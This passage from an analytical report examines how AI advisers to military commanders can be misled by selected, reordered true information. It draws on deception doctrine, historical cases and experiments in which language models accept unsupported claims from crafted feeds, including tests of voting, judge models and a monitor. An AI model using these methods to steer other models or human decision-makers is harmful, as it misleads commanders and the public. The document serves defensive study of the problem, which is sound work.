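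The models also don't account for any effects of wording or order. Milgrom notes that, without extra assumptions, "the form that a signal takes is theoretically irrelevant" to what it can convey, and lists satellite photographs and television news among the possible forms. An ideal reader reads the tenth document as carefully as the first and draws the same conclusion from any faithful rewording. So of the opponent's four means of influence, selection and timing work on the ideal reader to some extent, while repetition and placement should have no effect. If shuffling ten true documents changes an adviser's answer, the adviser is neither the naive nor the sceptical reader of these models, and its error may go beyond the naive reader's 0.67.

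## Military deception doctrine and the historical cases

Military planners expect to face a staff that is short of time and a commander who already has a theory, rather than the ideal reader of those models. They study how information travels from the staff to the commander. The fullest public account of their methods is American. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-13.4* (2017 revision) covers operations that involve several services, and the U.S. Army's *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019) covers the Army's part. The joint publication had restricted distribution, according to the Federation of American Scientists, while the Army published its manual openly.

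Both texts judge a deception by what the opponent does. Under the Joint Chiefs' "see, think, do" method, the enemy commander has to see an event, accept it as valid, and then act, or fail to act, in a way that helps the deceiver. They give an example from the Second World War in which belief was not enough. An American unit of 1,100 men, the 23rd Headquarters Special Troops, posed as a tank force massing opposite a weak German division. The division and the German army commander both believed it, but the commander expected the tanks to overrun him and attacked first, which the Americans had not wanted.

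### How information reaches the commander

Conduits are the routes by which information reaches a commander, including spies, sensors, open-source collection and the news media. A filter is any point on a conduit that combines reports, summarises them or adds bias. A simple conduit takes data straight to the decision-maker, while a complex one has at least one filter, which may change the content, add context or delay delivery.

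An AI adviser is a filter by this definition. The U.S. Army already wants its planners to find out how an enemy staff compares courses of action, including its use of "automated decision aids". But the Joint Chiefs of Staff stress that the target is the commander who can give the order, and that the collection system is normally only a means of reaching that person. Misleading an AI adviser therefore gains the deceiver nothing if the commander ignores it.

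Planners also look for competing observables, which are anything that might contradict the story. In the two-port case, the notice closing a southern berth is one. A planner can conceal it, disable the conduit that would carry it, or accept the risk that the enemy will see it. If the adviser's own ranking system drops the notice, the planner gets the benefit of concealment without doing anything.

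The longer the conduit, the earlier the deceiver must start the display. Suppose the landing in the south is set for six on Friday morning. The brigade needs a day to drive north, the commander half a day to decide, and the collectors a day to gather and report information, so the barges must be visible in the north by six on Tuesday evening. If an AI adviser cuts the collectors' day to an hour, the deceiver can wait until five on Wednesday afternoon. The faster adviser gives the commander fresher information, but it also lets the deceiver shorten the period in which someone might see through the display.

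### Truth as the main ingredient

American doctrine prefers true material for practical reasons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend a "very high ratio of actual (truthful) versus deceptive indicators", because the enemy will check the story. The U.S. Army's maxim "Minimize falsehood" means using only as much false information as the job needs, a principle the Army compares to economy of force. Evidence that contradicts the story can expose any false item. An enemy that finds verifiable facts wherever it looks is also more likely to accept the few items it cannot verify.

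Both texts list ways to damage the information an enemy uses to make decisions. Without lying, planners can make the enemy wrongly believe that its information is complete, or lead it to misjudge which information is relevant. The Army's list also includes showing the enemy true information that supports the deception story, which the joint list of two years earlier does not.

Military deception doctrine uses true information but has no separate category for deception without falsehood. The closest categories are the feint, a real attack that misleads the enemy about the main one, and the demonstration, a show of real force without contact. A ruse, by contrast, is usually defined as involving the exposure of false information to the enemy's intelligence collectors. A planner trained on these texts would probably mix true and false material whenever that worked better, so a defender should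 not expect an opponent to limit itself to true information on principle.

### Raising doubt, lowering doubt and Magruder's principle

Deception can increase the enemy's uncertainty or reduce it. The first kind presents several plausible threats so that the enemy delays or spreads its forces, and the Army recommends it against indecisive commanders who avoid risk. The second kind makes the enemy confident in a wrong conclusion and is suited to deceiving strong-minded commanders. Operation Bodyguard, the Allied deception plan for the 1944 invasion of France, did both. It threatened landings in Norway and the Balkans, which spread German attention, while persuading the Germans that any landing in France would come at the Pas-de-Calais, well east of Normandy.

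The Joint Chiefs of Staff say the second kind aims to make the enemy "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong". The phrase comes from *Stratagem* (Whaley, 1969), a study of deception and surprise in twentieth-century wars. In a later book on the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, Whaley argued that the Germans achieved surprise this way. They could not hide some three million men on the Soviet border, and Soviet intelligence reported them. But Stalin expected Hitler to issue an ultimatum before attacking, and German rumours encouraged that belief, so the troops looked like a way to put pressure on him before making a demand.

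Stalin's expectation made the task easier, which illustrates Magruder's principle that it is generally easier to maintain an existing belief than to change it. The principle is named after John Magruder, a Confederate general in the American Civil War. In 1862 he faced a much larger Union army under George McClellan, who already tended to overestimate his enemy. Magruder marched the same soldiers past the Union lines repeatedly, so that observers counted them several times, and he painted logs to look like cannon. The cannon were fake, but each Union observer who reported a marching column was telling the truth. The error came from treating the columns as different ones, which is a case of missed source dependence.

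Reinforcing a belief is easier than changing it, and much of the reason is arithmetic, though the U.S. Army explains it by human bias. Suppose a German commander in 1944 thinks the target is Calais with 80 per cent probability and Normandy with 20. A report that is twice as likely if the target is Calais as if it is Normandy raises Calais to 89 per cent. An equally strong report pointing to Normandy lowers Calais only to 67. A deceiver would need three reports of that second kind to make the commander favour Normandy, but none to keep him favouring Calais, even if one such report leaked.

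Even an unbiased adviser would be easier to steer towards what it already considers likely. Bias makes it easier still to steer if the adviser also discounts unwelcome reports or stops looking for them.

### Reflexive control

Soviet and Russian theorists developed a similar idea called reflexive control, which means giving an opponent specially prepared information so that it voluntarily makes a decision the sender chose in advance. The mathematician and psychologist Vladimir Lefebvre introduced the term in 1965, according to *Reflexive Control Russo-Ukraine War*, an article in the Dutch journal Militaire Spectator. Soviet officers then adapted the idea for military use. *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military* (Thomas, 2004) is the main English-language survey.

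The sender first models how the opponent reasons. Colonel S. Leonenko, one of the military writers Thomas discusses, used the word "filter" for the concepts, knowledge and experience that an opponent uses to separate useful information from useless and true from false. The sender looks for the weak point in that filter. Leonenko's meaning of "filter" is broader than the American one because it includes the commander's own mind.

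Leonenko also ranked each side by how far it allows for the other's reasoning. A side that ignores its opponent has degree zero. A side that models its opponent but assumes the opponent isn't modelling it has degree one. A side that allows for a degree-one opponent has degree two, and so on. In the two-port example, a commander who takes the northern barges at face value has degree one, the opponent who stages them has degree two, and a commander who suspects staging has degree three.

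According to Thomas, the side with the higher degree has the better chance of winning. That seems true only if that side has judged its opponent correctly. A commander at degree three who faces an opponent at degree zero will see a trick in an honest build-up and may therefore send the brigade to the wrong port.

Some of the methods in this literature do not require false information. The American analyst Clifford Reid's list of ten mechanisms, which Thomas reproduces, included giving the opponent an incomplete picture and passing on "portions of the truth". The Russian writer Colonel S. A. Komov listed "pacification", which leads the opponent to mistake preparations for an attack for routine training, and overload, which means sending the opponent a large amount of conflicting information. The individual reports could be accurate in both of Komov's methods.

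Thomas writes that reflexive control can work against human or computer-based decision-making. In 1995, Leonenko thought that computers might make it harder, because they process data quickly and can expose a manipulation, or easier, because they lack human intuition. He was writing about systems very different from language models, so his view is useful mainly as evidence that Russian officers considered early on how computers might affect reflexive control.

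The literature is weak evidence that manipulation using only true information works. Thomas's most detailed examples depend on fabrication. In 1993 the Russian security services staged a radio conversation about storming the parliament building for the politicians occupying it to overhear. During the Cold War the Soviet Union paraded fake missiles in front of foreign attachés and planted further evidence for Western intelligence to find. The concept of reflexive control is also so broad that it explains almost any setback. Some Russians regard the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s as reflexive control because it led Moscow to spend money, but a real programme could have had that effect without any plan to deceive.

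### What was true, withheld and invented

Few of the famous cases contain only true material. The table sorts five of them by what is publicly known.

| Case | True | Withheld | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannae, 216 BCE | Weaker infantry in the centre of Hannibal's line | The plan to surround the Romans | Nothing known |
| Normandy, 1944 | The build-up in England; Garbo's warning on D-Day | Normandy as the site of the main landing | Agents, an army group, equipment and radio traffic |
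| Egypt, 1973 | Repeated mobilisations and exercises | The purpose of the last one | The claim that the last one was an exercise |
| Kherson and Kharkiv, 2022 | Preparations for a southern offensive, then the offensive | Preparations near Kharkiv | Little that is public |
| American bombers, 2025 | Bombers flying west over the Pacific | Bombers flying east to Iran | Nothing known |

Two US Army officers, Askew and Salinas, use Cannae as a model in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Hannibal placed his Gauls and Spaniards in the centre, where they looked likely to break, and the Romans attacked them with most of their army. His stronger African infantry and his cavalry then closed in from the sides. The Romans could see nearly all of his troops but misread their purpose. Askew and Salinas describe this as an illusion built on "accurate, if misleading, information". However,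 the main ancient accounts date from generations after the battle, and historians have largely inferred Hannibal's intentions from the result.

Askew and Salinas also discuss Fortitude South, the part of the 1944 deception plan that suggested an attack at Calais. The Allies could not hide nearly two million troops and several thousand ships, so they tried to mislead the Germans about their purpose. Much of what the Germans saw was real, including the bombing of other parts of Europe and the presence in England of General George Patton, whom the Germans expected to lead the main attack. But Patton's army there did not exist. *What's the context* (2014), an article on the British government's history blog, lists dummy aircraft and landing craft, simulated radio traffic and a US army group among the inventions.

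The double agent Juan Pujol, whom the British called Garbo, shows how a true report can support false ones. According to MI5's *Agent GARBO*, he and his British case officer invented 27 sub-agents, each with a life story. The Germans thought these agents were a real spy ring working for them in Britain. Early on 6 June 1944, before German defenders had sighted the fleet, Garbo radioed a genuine warning that the invasion had begun. County Highway's *Operation Fortitude* (2024) recounts that his German handlers weren't listening and picked up the message too late to use it. The British had planned for the warning to do little harm, and it made Garbo look like an excellent source whose handlers had let him down.

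Three days later, Garbo used the reputation that his true message had improved to pass on a false one. The German high command had authorised moving powerful reserves to Normandy. In a long message on 9 June, he advised against it, saying that the decisive attack would probably come near Calais. Thames & Hudson's *GARBO* calls this a critical intervention. An adviser that ranks sources by past accuracy would be vulnerable to the same method, and checking the true message would only have raised Garbo's score.

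Egypt's preparations for the war of October 1973 relied on repetition. The U.S. Army reports that Egypt mobilised reservists 23 times before it attacked Israel. An analyst who had watched 23 mobilisations end without war might have assumed that each had the same unknown chance of being real. Using a standard rule that adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, the analyst would have put the chance that the next one was real at 1 in 25, or 4 per cent. The error is in the assumption, because Egypt could choose which mobilisation would be real. Israeli military intelligence also believed that Egypt would not attack before it had acquired better long-range aircraft, so the mobilisations that ended without war confirmed what it already thought.

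The Army adds that one source repeatedly gave Israel false dates for the war, and that nobody believed him when he finally gave the right one. If that source was Ashraf Marwan, an Egyptian official who spied for Israel, the second claim is wrong. His warning the night before the war led Israel to begin a general mobilisation the next morning, only hours before the attack.

In the summer of 2022 Ukrainian officials spoke openly about retaking Kherson, in the south, and Ukrainian artillery struck the bridges that supplied the Russian troops there. Russia moved units south, some from the east. The southern offensive began on 29 August. On 6 September Ukraine also attacked in the Kharkiv region, in the north-east, where the Russian line was thin, and it recaptured Izium and Kupiansk within days. The southern offensive was real too, since Ukraine retook the city of Kherson in November.

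Russian analysts who expected an attack in the south were right. Their mistake was to leave too few troops in the north-east, as though an attack in the south ruled out one there. An AI adviser could make the same mistake if a commander asked it where the attack would come, because the question implies a single attack. It is unclear whether Ukraine planned the whole sequence as a deception. A Ukrainian special forces spokesman described it that way afterwards, but commanders may have noticed a weak sector and attacked it.

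On 21 June 2025 American B-2 bombers flew west from Missouri over the Pacific, and flight trackers and news organisations reported the movement. Seven others flew east with little radio traffic and bombed Iranian nuclear sites that night. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said afterwards that the western group had been a decoy. Two days before the strike, the White House had also released a statement that President Trump would decide whether to attack "within the next two weeks". The strike was consistent with the literal wording of that statement.

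Every public report of the western flight could have been both accurate and misleading. The flight may not have affected Iran's response, however. Israel had been bombing Iranian air defences for more than a week, and those defences might have failed to stop the eastern group even without a decoy.

### RYAN, an alarm without a deceiver

The nearest precedent for a model-based adviser is RYAN, a Soviet programme in which no enemy had to select the evidence. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence began it in 1981 to give early warning of a Western first strike, and named it after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. It combined a computer model with worldwide intelligence collection.

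*The Soviet "War Scare"*, a 1990 review by the US president's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, describes a Soviet model that measured the balance of power using a database of about 40,000 weighted items on military, economic and political strength. The model set American power at 100 and scored Soviet power against it. KGB experts considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 and dangerously inferior below 40, and by 1984 the score was about 45. Soviet alarm at the score depended on an assumption that the United States would be tempted to attack if it gained a decisive lead. More data could change the score but could not show whether that assumption was right.

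Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence, later published some of Moscow's instructions for detecting preparations for an attack. Officers were to watch for signs such as lights on late in government buildings, unusual numbers of parked cars and changes in blood donation. By his account, his colleagues did not expect an attack but reported the signs because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow treated this information as grounds for more concern and asked for more reports.

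In the earlier example of ten indicators, an opponent hid the negative reports. Honest collectors who report only what they were asked to find can cause the same error on a larger scale. Suppose there are 300 signs, and each appears in 5 per cent of ordinary weeks and 10 per cent of weeks before an attack, independently of the others. An ordinary week will produce about 15 positive signs. An analyst who starts at even odds and receives only those 15 reports will calculate odds of about 33,000 to 1 in favour of an attack. If the analyst also counts the 285 absent signs, the odds become about 150 to 1 against.

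The reports were also less independent than they looked, because officers in different capitals worked from similar lists. Their agreement partly reflected what Moscow had asked them to find. An AI adviser that searches only for signs of an attack could create the same problem without an opponent's help.

The comparison has limits because public sources don't show exactly how the KGB combined street-level signs with the computer's score, and much of the story depends on Gordievsky's account. The historian Simon Miles has also argued that RYAN was still rudimentary in 1983 and that later accounts exaggerate that year's war scare. The case is therefore better evidence of how a warning system can select its own alarming input than of how close RYAN came to causing a war.

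### What law and policy allow

The law of war does not favour deception that uses true information over deception that uses false information. According to the U.S. Army, permitted ruses include feigned attacks, dummy guns, fake radio messages and planted false information. Moving real barges to suggest a landing is also an ordinary ruse. The law prohibits killing or wounding an enemy by perfidy, which means inviting the enemy to believe that the law of war gives someone protection and then betraying that trust, for example by pretending to surrender in order to attack.

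American policy also restricts whom deception may affect. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say deception activities must not "explicitly or implicitly" target, mislead or try to influence the US Congress, public or news media. Yet their definition of a conduit includes open-source intelligence and "foreign and domestic news media". The restriction matters more for open sources because a true report meant for an enemy's AI adviser may have to pass through channels that Americans also read.

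The policy requires reviewers to "eliminate, minimize, or mitigate" the possibility of influence at home, which allows some to remain. The June 2025 bomber deception shows why such influence is hard to avoid, since American readers saw the same misleading reports as Iranian officers. Whether that broke the rule depends on whether misleading someone as a foreseeable side effect counts as targeting them. A public explanation after the strike, such as Caine's, corrects the record, but only after people have been misled.

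A deception can also mislead the side that runs it. Both texts require staffs to isolate its by-products so that their own commander does not mistake them for facts. This is difficult when an AI adviser collects open sources automatically. Labeling the misleading items would require telling the adviser's operators about the plan, but doctrine limits that knowledge to as few people as possible.

These rules on domestic audiences bind the United States. An opponent may have no equivalent, so a defender cannot rely on them.

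### How far to trust the record

Collections of historical cases can overstate how often deception works, because successful deceptions are more likely to enter the record. One estimate gives deception at least an 80 per cent chance of producing surprise. In an invented example, armies attempt 200 deceptions and 80 succeed, a rate of 40 per cent. If historians learn of 80 per cent of the successes and 15 per cent of the failures, they will know of 64 successes and 18 failures. The apparent success rate will then be 78 per cent, nearly double the real one, even though every recorded case is true.

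People also embellish stories of military deception. Officers who planned a deception have reason to credit it with the victory, and defeated commanders may prefer to say they were outwitted than admit they were careless. Instructors want examples with a clear lesson. In 1940, a German aircraft came down in Belgium carrying invasion plans, and Belgium took them seriously enough to warn other governments and put its army on alert. The U.S. Army's account instead says the Belgians dismissed the documents as a trick because they had been too easy to obtain.

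Separating the effect of the true material is even harder. The Allies learned from decoded German messages that German troops were staying in Norway in 1944, and concluded that the threat of a landing there had worked. The troops might have stayed anyway, since Hitler had long worried about Norway. German commanders had their own reasons to expect a landing at Calais, and also received real sightings, false radio traffic and Garbo's messages. No archive can show what they would have done if the Allies had given them only the true reports.

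## Experiments that arrange true reports to suggest a conclusion

An experiment can give a reader only true reports, arranged to mislead, and count how often the reader draws the wrong conclusion, which the archives of 1944 cannot show. A group at the University of Liverpool has run the most direct experiments of this kind, using language models as both senders and receivers. *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, January 2026) introduced the method, and *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, November 2026) reported an extended study.

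Both papers require each post in a feed to be true on its own, meaning consistent with the record of the event. The January paper also requires the whole feed to make a fabricated account seem more probable to the reader than the real one. For the whole feed, the extended study requires only that the reader accept a claim that the posts do not establish, whether or not the claim is true. This second criterion, unsupported acceptance, describes the experiments better because nobody had shown that all of the claims were false.

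### Making the feeds

The experiments used Twitter posts about six news events of 2014 and 2015: the attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo, a siege at a Sydney café, the protests in Ferguson, a shooting in Ottawa, the crash of a Germanwings airliner, and Vladimir Putin's unexplained absence from public view. Earlier researchers had sorted the posts into rumours and true reports. The Liverpool group used 4,950 true reports as evidence and 1,090 rumours as targets, meaning the claims that a feed should lead its reader to accept.

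Three copies of GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, produced the feeds. One used true items to write a narrative that made the target conclusion plausible without presenting it as fact. Another split the narrative into short posts and ordered them. The third compared each draft with the source items, scored how strongly it suggested the target conclusion, and requested revisions. A typical Charlie Hebdo feed had seven posts. The posts appeared under several invented publishers' names in a simulation that no real users saw.

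The receiving model first read the feed without seeing the target and reported what it took to be the main claim, with its reasons and confidence. It then saw the target and answered whether the feed supported that claim. Each of 14 receiving models did this five times per target, starting afresh each time.

### Thirteen people in a café

In December 2014 a gunman held 18 people in a Sydney café. During the siege a rumour spread that there were 13 hostages. The feed for this target had six posts, which reported that police had surrounded the café, that people were visible through the windows, that several people were inside, and that someone had counted 13. The receiving model accepted the target in three of five runs, and one of its explanations was that "Multiple sources indicate 13 hostages". A judge model that reviewed the feed afterwards also accepted the target.

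The posts did not establish who the 13 were. They might have been everyone in the café, or only the people visible from the street. Suppose a reader starts with a 10 per cent probability that there are exactly 13 hostages, and that a count of 13 is three times as likely to appear if there are 13 as if there is some other number. The probability rises to 25 per cent. The reader can honestly say that the feed supports the rumour, because the count is some evidence for it, but should still answer "probably not" if asked whether the rumour is true.

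According to Hu and colleagues' January paper, the receiver is asked whether it believes the target, but according to their extended study, it is asked whether the feed supports the target. Some acceptances may therefore reflect a loose reading of "supports" more than a false belief.

The wording of the posts also matters. The published summary of the Sydney feed ends with "13 confirmed". If a post used that phrase among reports about hostages, it nearly stated the target conclusion. The model that checked each post for accuracy also had to make the feed persuasive, so it was hardly an independent fact-checker.

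### How often the models accepted the targets

Twelve of the 14 models accepted the target in more than 65 per cent of runs. The average was 74.4 per cent for the proprietary models and 70.3 per cent for those with publicly available weights.

| Family | Share of runs in which each model accepted the target (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT | 4.1: 65.9; 4.1-mini: 72.7; 4o: 77.4; 4o-mini: 83.1; 4.1-nano: 85.5 |
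| Claude Haiku | 4.5: 42.4; 3.5: 76.7; 3: 91.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3B: 55.4; 7B: 67.1; 14B: 71.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 1.5B: 71.6; 7B: 79.2; 14B: 76.8 |

The feeds caused most of this acceptance. In a separate test, Hu and colleagues asked three open-weight models about the same kind of target. The models accepted between 6 and 20 per cent of targets with no feed, and between 57 and 89 per cent after reading one. A fairer comparison would be with an ordinary set of true reports about the same event, but neither paper gives an acceptance rate for the same targets after such a feed.

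The main results also seem to rest on far fewer than 1,090 targets. The Putin event has 126 listed targets, or 630 runs per model, yet most of its published rates are multiples of one-thirtieth (such as 16.7, 20.0 and 66.7 per cent), which is the pattern that six targets with five runs each would produce. The same arithmetic gives 11 targets for the Germanwings crash, where the papers list 144, and about 158 for all six events together. The extended study also had 158 targets left after it removed duplicates for its later tests. Acceptance rates of 70 per cent on 158 targets are still alarming, but the figures for single events deserve little weight.

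Some of the target rumours turned out to be false, and nobody had verified the others. The January paper marks all six of its sample targets as false, including the claim that the Ottawa gunman was a convert to Islam. News reports after the attack described him as a convert, so the models that accepted this claim were probably correct, even if the posts did not justify that conclusion.

Both papers emphasize the models' confidence. In 56 of 84 combinations of model and event, the model both accepted the target and reported a confidence of 0.8 or more in at least half of all runs. However, the model gave that confidence score for its own first report, which it wrote before it saw the target. A model might have been 90 per cent sure that a siege was under way, but much less sure of the number of hostages it later accepted.

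### Newer models and genuine images

All 14 models date from 2024 or 2025. Acceptance fell from 91.5 to 42.4 per cent over three generations of Claude Haiku, but a third Liverpool paper makes it doubtful that the problem is disappearing. *VisualMontage* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models that can read images, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 544 claims about 61 videos. The videos contradict every claim, so accepting one is a mistake.

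The sender in this experiment picks between 5 and 12 genuine frames from a video, orders them, and gives some of them factual captions. In the paper's example of a flood rescue, the sender shows a photograph of residents waiting and then one of a rescue boat leaving. Leaving out the evacuation in between suggests that the crew abandoned the residents.

On average, the six proprietary models accepted 61.9 per cent of the false claims and the six open-weight models accepted 68.7 per cent. GPT-6 Sol accepted 62.3 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5.5 accepted 63.8 per cent. The study also included a comparison that the text experiments lack, in which the same models saw frames sampled from the whole video in their original order. The averages were then 7.6 and 9.0 per cent respectively, and Sonnet accepted 1.1 per cent. A separate model audited the feeds and judged that 93 per cent of them were factual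 and contained no single item that was persuasive on its own. Counting only those feeds hardly changes the results.

These figures can't be compared directly with the text results, because the material and the targets are different. But they show that models current in late 2026 still make this kind of error at a high rate when someone has carefully chosen the evidence.

### Five votes and a judge

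Hu and colleagues' extended study tested whether an organisation could catch the error by asking several times or by adding a reviewer. When a target counted as accepted only if at least three of five runs accepted it, acceptance ranged from 59.6 to 75.0 per cent across the four model families. A judge model that read the feed and the five runs' reports accepted between 57.7 and 69.5 per cent of targets.

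Voting helps only if the runs make different mistakes and each is right more often than not. If each of five runs had an independent 70 per cent chance of accepting any given target, a majority would accept 84 per cent of targets, so voting would make matters worse. In the experiment, voting left acceptance close to the rate for single runs, which suggests that a feed that misleads one run of a model usually misleads most of the others. This is another case of source dependence, since five readings of one feed contain no more evidence than one.

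The judge was the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, which had accepted 76.8 per cent of targets when it was a receiver, and it had no sources beyond the feed and the reports. The result therefore shows that a susceptible model doesn't become reliable when it reviews other models' work on the same evidence. The experiment didn't test a stronger judge with access to other reporting.

In the image experiments, how much judges helped depended on the pairing of receiver and judge, but 35 per cent of the false claims were still accepted with the best pairing and 77 per cent with the worst. Judges can also introduce errors. Hu and colleagues found that, on the emergency-response videos, a judge that saw only the feed accepted 42 per cent of the claims that the first model had correctly rejected.

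### Removing the most influential post

The extended study then looked for the most persuasive posts. For six open-weight models, Hu and colleagues measured each post's "belief pull", which is how much the odds of the answer "true" change when the model sees only that post rather than no post. They then deleted the post with the strongest pull from the complete feed and compared the effect with that of deleting a random other post. The test used 223 feeds for 37 targets.

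Deleting the strongest post reversed the verdict from true to false in 15.5 per cent of feeds, against 4.8 per cent for a random post. These percentages include feeds whose conclusion the model had never accepted. Among the feeds whose conclusion it had accepted, deleting the strongest post reversed the verdict in 8 to 48 per cent, depending on the model. So one post often mattered a good deal, but a defender who found and removed the single most suggestive report would usually still have a misled adviser.

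When the researchers inserted the strongest posts into 349 ordinary feeds about the same events, belief in the target barely changed on average. A post's influence depended on the posts around it, as one would expect if the model was combining them into a story.

A defender could spot misleading feeds more easily if they left a recognisable trace in the model's responses. One candidate was response dispersion, the paper's term for the spread in how strongly a feed's posts move the model. Attack feeds contained some posts that moved the model a lot and others that hardly moved it, while ordinary reports had a more even effect. To check whether this was a sign of deception, the researchers built artificial worlds in which they knew every fact and could test whether a set of fragments proved a claim. They then had the same production team write up fragments that did prove the target claim.

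The honest narratives had the same uneven pattern. When the alarm threshold was set so that only a tenth of plain, unnarrated fragment lists exceeded it, 73 to 100 per cent of attack feeds set off the alarm, depending on the model, but so did 81 to 100 per cent of the honest ones. This makes sense, because a decisive piece of evidence should move a reader more than the items around it. The strength of a report's influence on an adviser therefore doesn't show whether that influence is justified, which is why the group's own defence, the Grounded Monitor, checks instead whether any post directly supports the claim.

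### Selection or storytelling

The text experiments mix two of the opponent's means of influence, because the production team chose which true items to use and also rewrote and ordered them. The difference matters for judging the threat because an opponent who has to rewrite reports needs accounts or outlets to publish them, while one who only selects reports can rely on other people's honest posts.

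More effort in composition led to higher acceptance. On Charlie Hebdo, the full procedure achieved 77.0 per cent acceptance, compared with 69.7 per cent without the separate ordering step, 63.5 per cent without the reviewer's revisions, and 26.8 per cent when a single prompt did everything at once. All four versions drew on the same pool of true reports, so the availability of suggestive facts alone does not explain the high rates. But the single prompt also selected its own material and used far fewer model calls, so the 50-point gap doesn't isolate the value of selection, wording or order.

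The artificial worlds let Hu and colleagues make a cleaner comparison, between full attacks and narratives that the same team had written from randomly chosen relevant fragments. The attack had the higher response dispersion in 42 to 55 per cent of pairings with a random-fragment narrative, about what chance would give, and in at least 90 per cent of pairings with a plain list of short fragments. Writing the fragments up as a narrative produced the higher dispersion, and careful selection added almost nothing. Because dispersion is not the same as acceptance, the comparison does not measure how many more targets a model accepts because someone chose the evidence.

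The image study is more informative because the sender cannot reword a photograph. Hu and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Luna the same feeds from the aerospace videos in different forms. It accepted 72 per cent of the false claims when it saw only the images, 64 per cent with the images and captions as published, and 42 per cent with only the captions. Choosing and arranging genuine material can therefore mislead a model without any narration. Accurate captions seem to have made the model somewhat more careful, perhaps because they specified what each picture showed. Shuffling frames from the whole video had almost no effect on acceptance, but the experiment did not test the choice of frames separately from their order within the attack feeds.

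### Does more reasoning make it worse?

The January paper offers two kinds of evidence for its claim that "stronger reasoning capabilities increase susceptibility". DeepSeek models, which were trained to reason at length, accepted more targets than Qwen models of the same size. The rates were 79.2 and 67.1 per cent at 7 billion parameters, and 76.8 and 71.9 per cent at 14 billion. When the researchers asked two small models to reason step by step about Charlie Hebdo, acceptance rose by 3.1 and 4.7 points.

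This evidence only weakly supports a general claim. The DeepSeek and Qwen models also differ in other parts of their training. The paper notes that the proprietary models show the opposite trend, and GPT-4.1 accepted fewer targets than its two smaller versions. The step-by-step test covers one event. If that event had about 35 targets, as the published rates suggest, the rise of 3.1 points is about six runs out of 175.

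The extended study revises the second increase to 6.8 points because it uses a different starting figure for the DeepSeek model (74.9 per cent instead of 77.0). Yet it draws a more cautious conclusion, shared by both papers, that asking these models to reason did not prevent the error. It is an open question whether reasoning makes current models more susceptible, and the results for two small models from 2024 and 2025 should not settle it.

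### How far the results carry over to a military adviser

The receiver in these experiments had to judge a claim that someone else had put to it. Neither paper reports how often the receiver's first open report mentioned the target conclusion unprompted. In the two-port case, the experiments are closer to asking an adviser whether the reports support a landing in the north than to asking where the landing will come. They are therefore most relevant to a commander who already has a theory and wants the adviser to check it, which is also the kind of commander deception planners prefer.

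The receiver also saw only the sender's posts. The January paper describes attack posts mixing with normal traffic, but in the experiments the production team supplied the whole feed. A military adviser would usually have other sources, some of which the opponent could not influence. The publishers were also invented, so the feeds combined true content with fake accounts. The results are therefore weak evidence of how hard such an operation would be to stop.

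All six events were civilian and famous, so they may have appeared in the models' training data. The extended study tested whether this mattered by replacing real names with fictional ones in otherwise identical feeds, and acceptance changed by less than three points. But when the production team wrote new feeds from evidence with fictional names, acceptance by the same three models fell by 20 to 25 points. The method's success apparently varies considerably between batches of feeds. None of the tests involved an opponent's military intentions, which may not yet be settled when the adviser has to answer.

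### Misleading documents that nobody arranged

It is easier to judge what a deliberate sender adds with a baseline for how badly models do when nobody is trying to fool them. Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, built the RAGuard dataset to measure this. It contains 2,648 claims by American presidential candidates, with true or false verdicts from the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, and 16,331 related Reddit posts. Eight models judged the claims with and without retrieved posts. They were told that the posts might be irrelevant or wrong.

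Every model did worse with the posts than without them. The table gives the accuracy of four of the eight.

| Model | No documents | One retrieved | Five retrieved | Misleading documents only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5% | 70.1% | 68.6% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0% | 66.9% | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 64.8% | 65.9% | 46.0% |
| o4-mini | 63.7% | 62.8% | 63.1% | 33.4% |

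The last column shows the largest losses, but it is partly circular, because Zeng and colleagues labelled a document misleading if GPT-4 judged the claim wrongly after reading it. These documents also misled other models, so the weakness is not peculiar to GPT-4. The middle columns are a better guide to ordinary use. The losses there range from half a point to 12 points, and some of that may be due to distraction, since nearly three-quarters of the posts in the collection were unrelated to the truth of the claim.

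RAGuard uses Reddit posts, which contain opinions and errors as well as facts, so it does not test manipulation by true information alone, but some of its cases come very close. In one, the models were given a claim about job growth in the 2000s and a document with accurate figures for 2024, and they applied the figures to the wrong decade. Four people who tried 64 of the claims did not have the models' problem. Two with ordinary political knowledge did better when they read the documents, and two experts did about equally well with or without them. This sample is too small to support a general comparison between humans and machines.

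In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) isolated the kind of mistake in the job-growth case. They wrote 959 multiple-choice questions about facts such as a state's minimum wage on a certain date. For each question they prepared a true statement about a different date, place or person, and a false statement, both pointing to the same wrong answer. They gave these statements to six open-weight models on questions the models could answer correctly unaided. The true statement led the models to the wrong answer in 29.3 per cent of cases and the false one in 75.4 per cent.

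Once a statement of the correct fact was added, the true but inapplicable statement misled the models in only 0.9 per cent of cases, while the false one still misled them in 21.0 per cent. Two true statements about different years don't conflict, so a model that has both can use the one that fits. This is encouraging for a defender who can give the adviser the missing fact, and it suggests that the Liverpool feeds succeeded partly because the models had no report pointing the other way. But a minimum wage is on record, whereas no single document in the commander's store states where the landing will come. A notice about a closed southern berth would be just one more clue for the adviser to weigh against the barges.

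## Experiments on repetition, order and emphasis

An ideal reader would give a notice about a closed berth the same weight regardless of how many barge reports surround it or which document comes first. Researchers have tested whether language models do the same by keeping the information fixed and changing only its presentation.

### What a copy is worth

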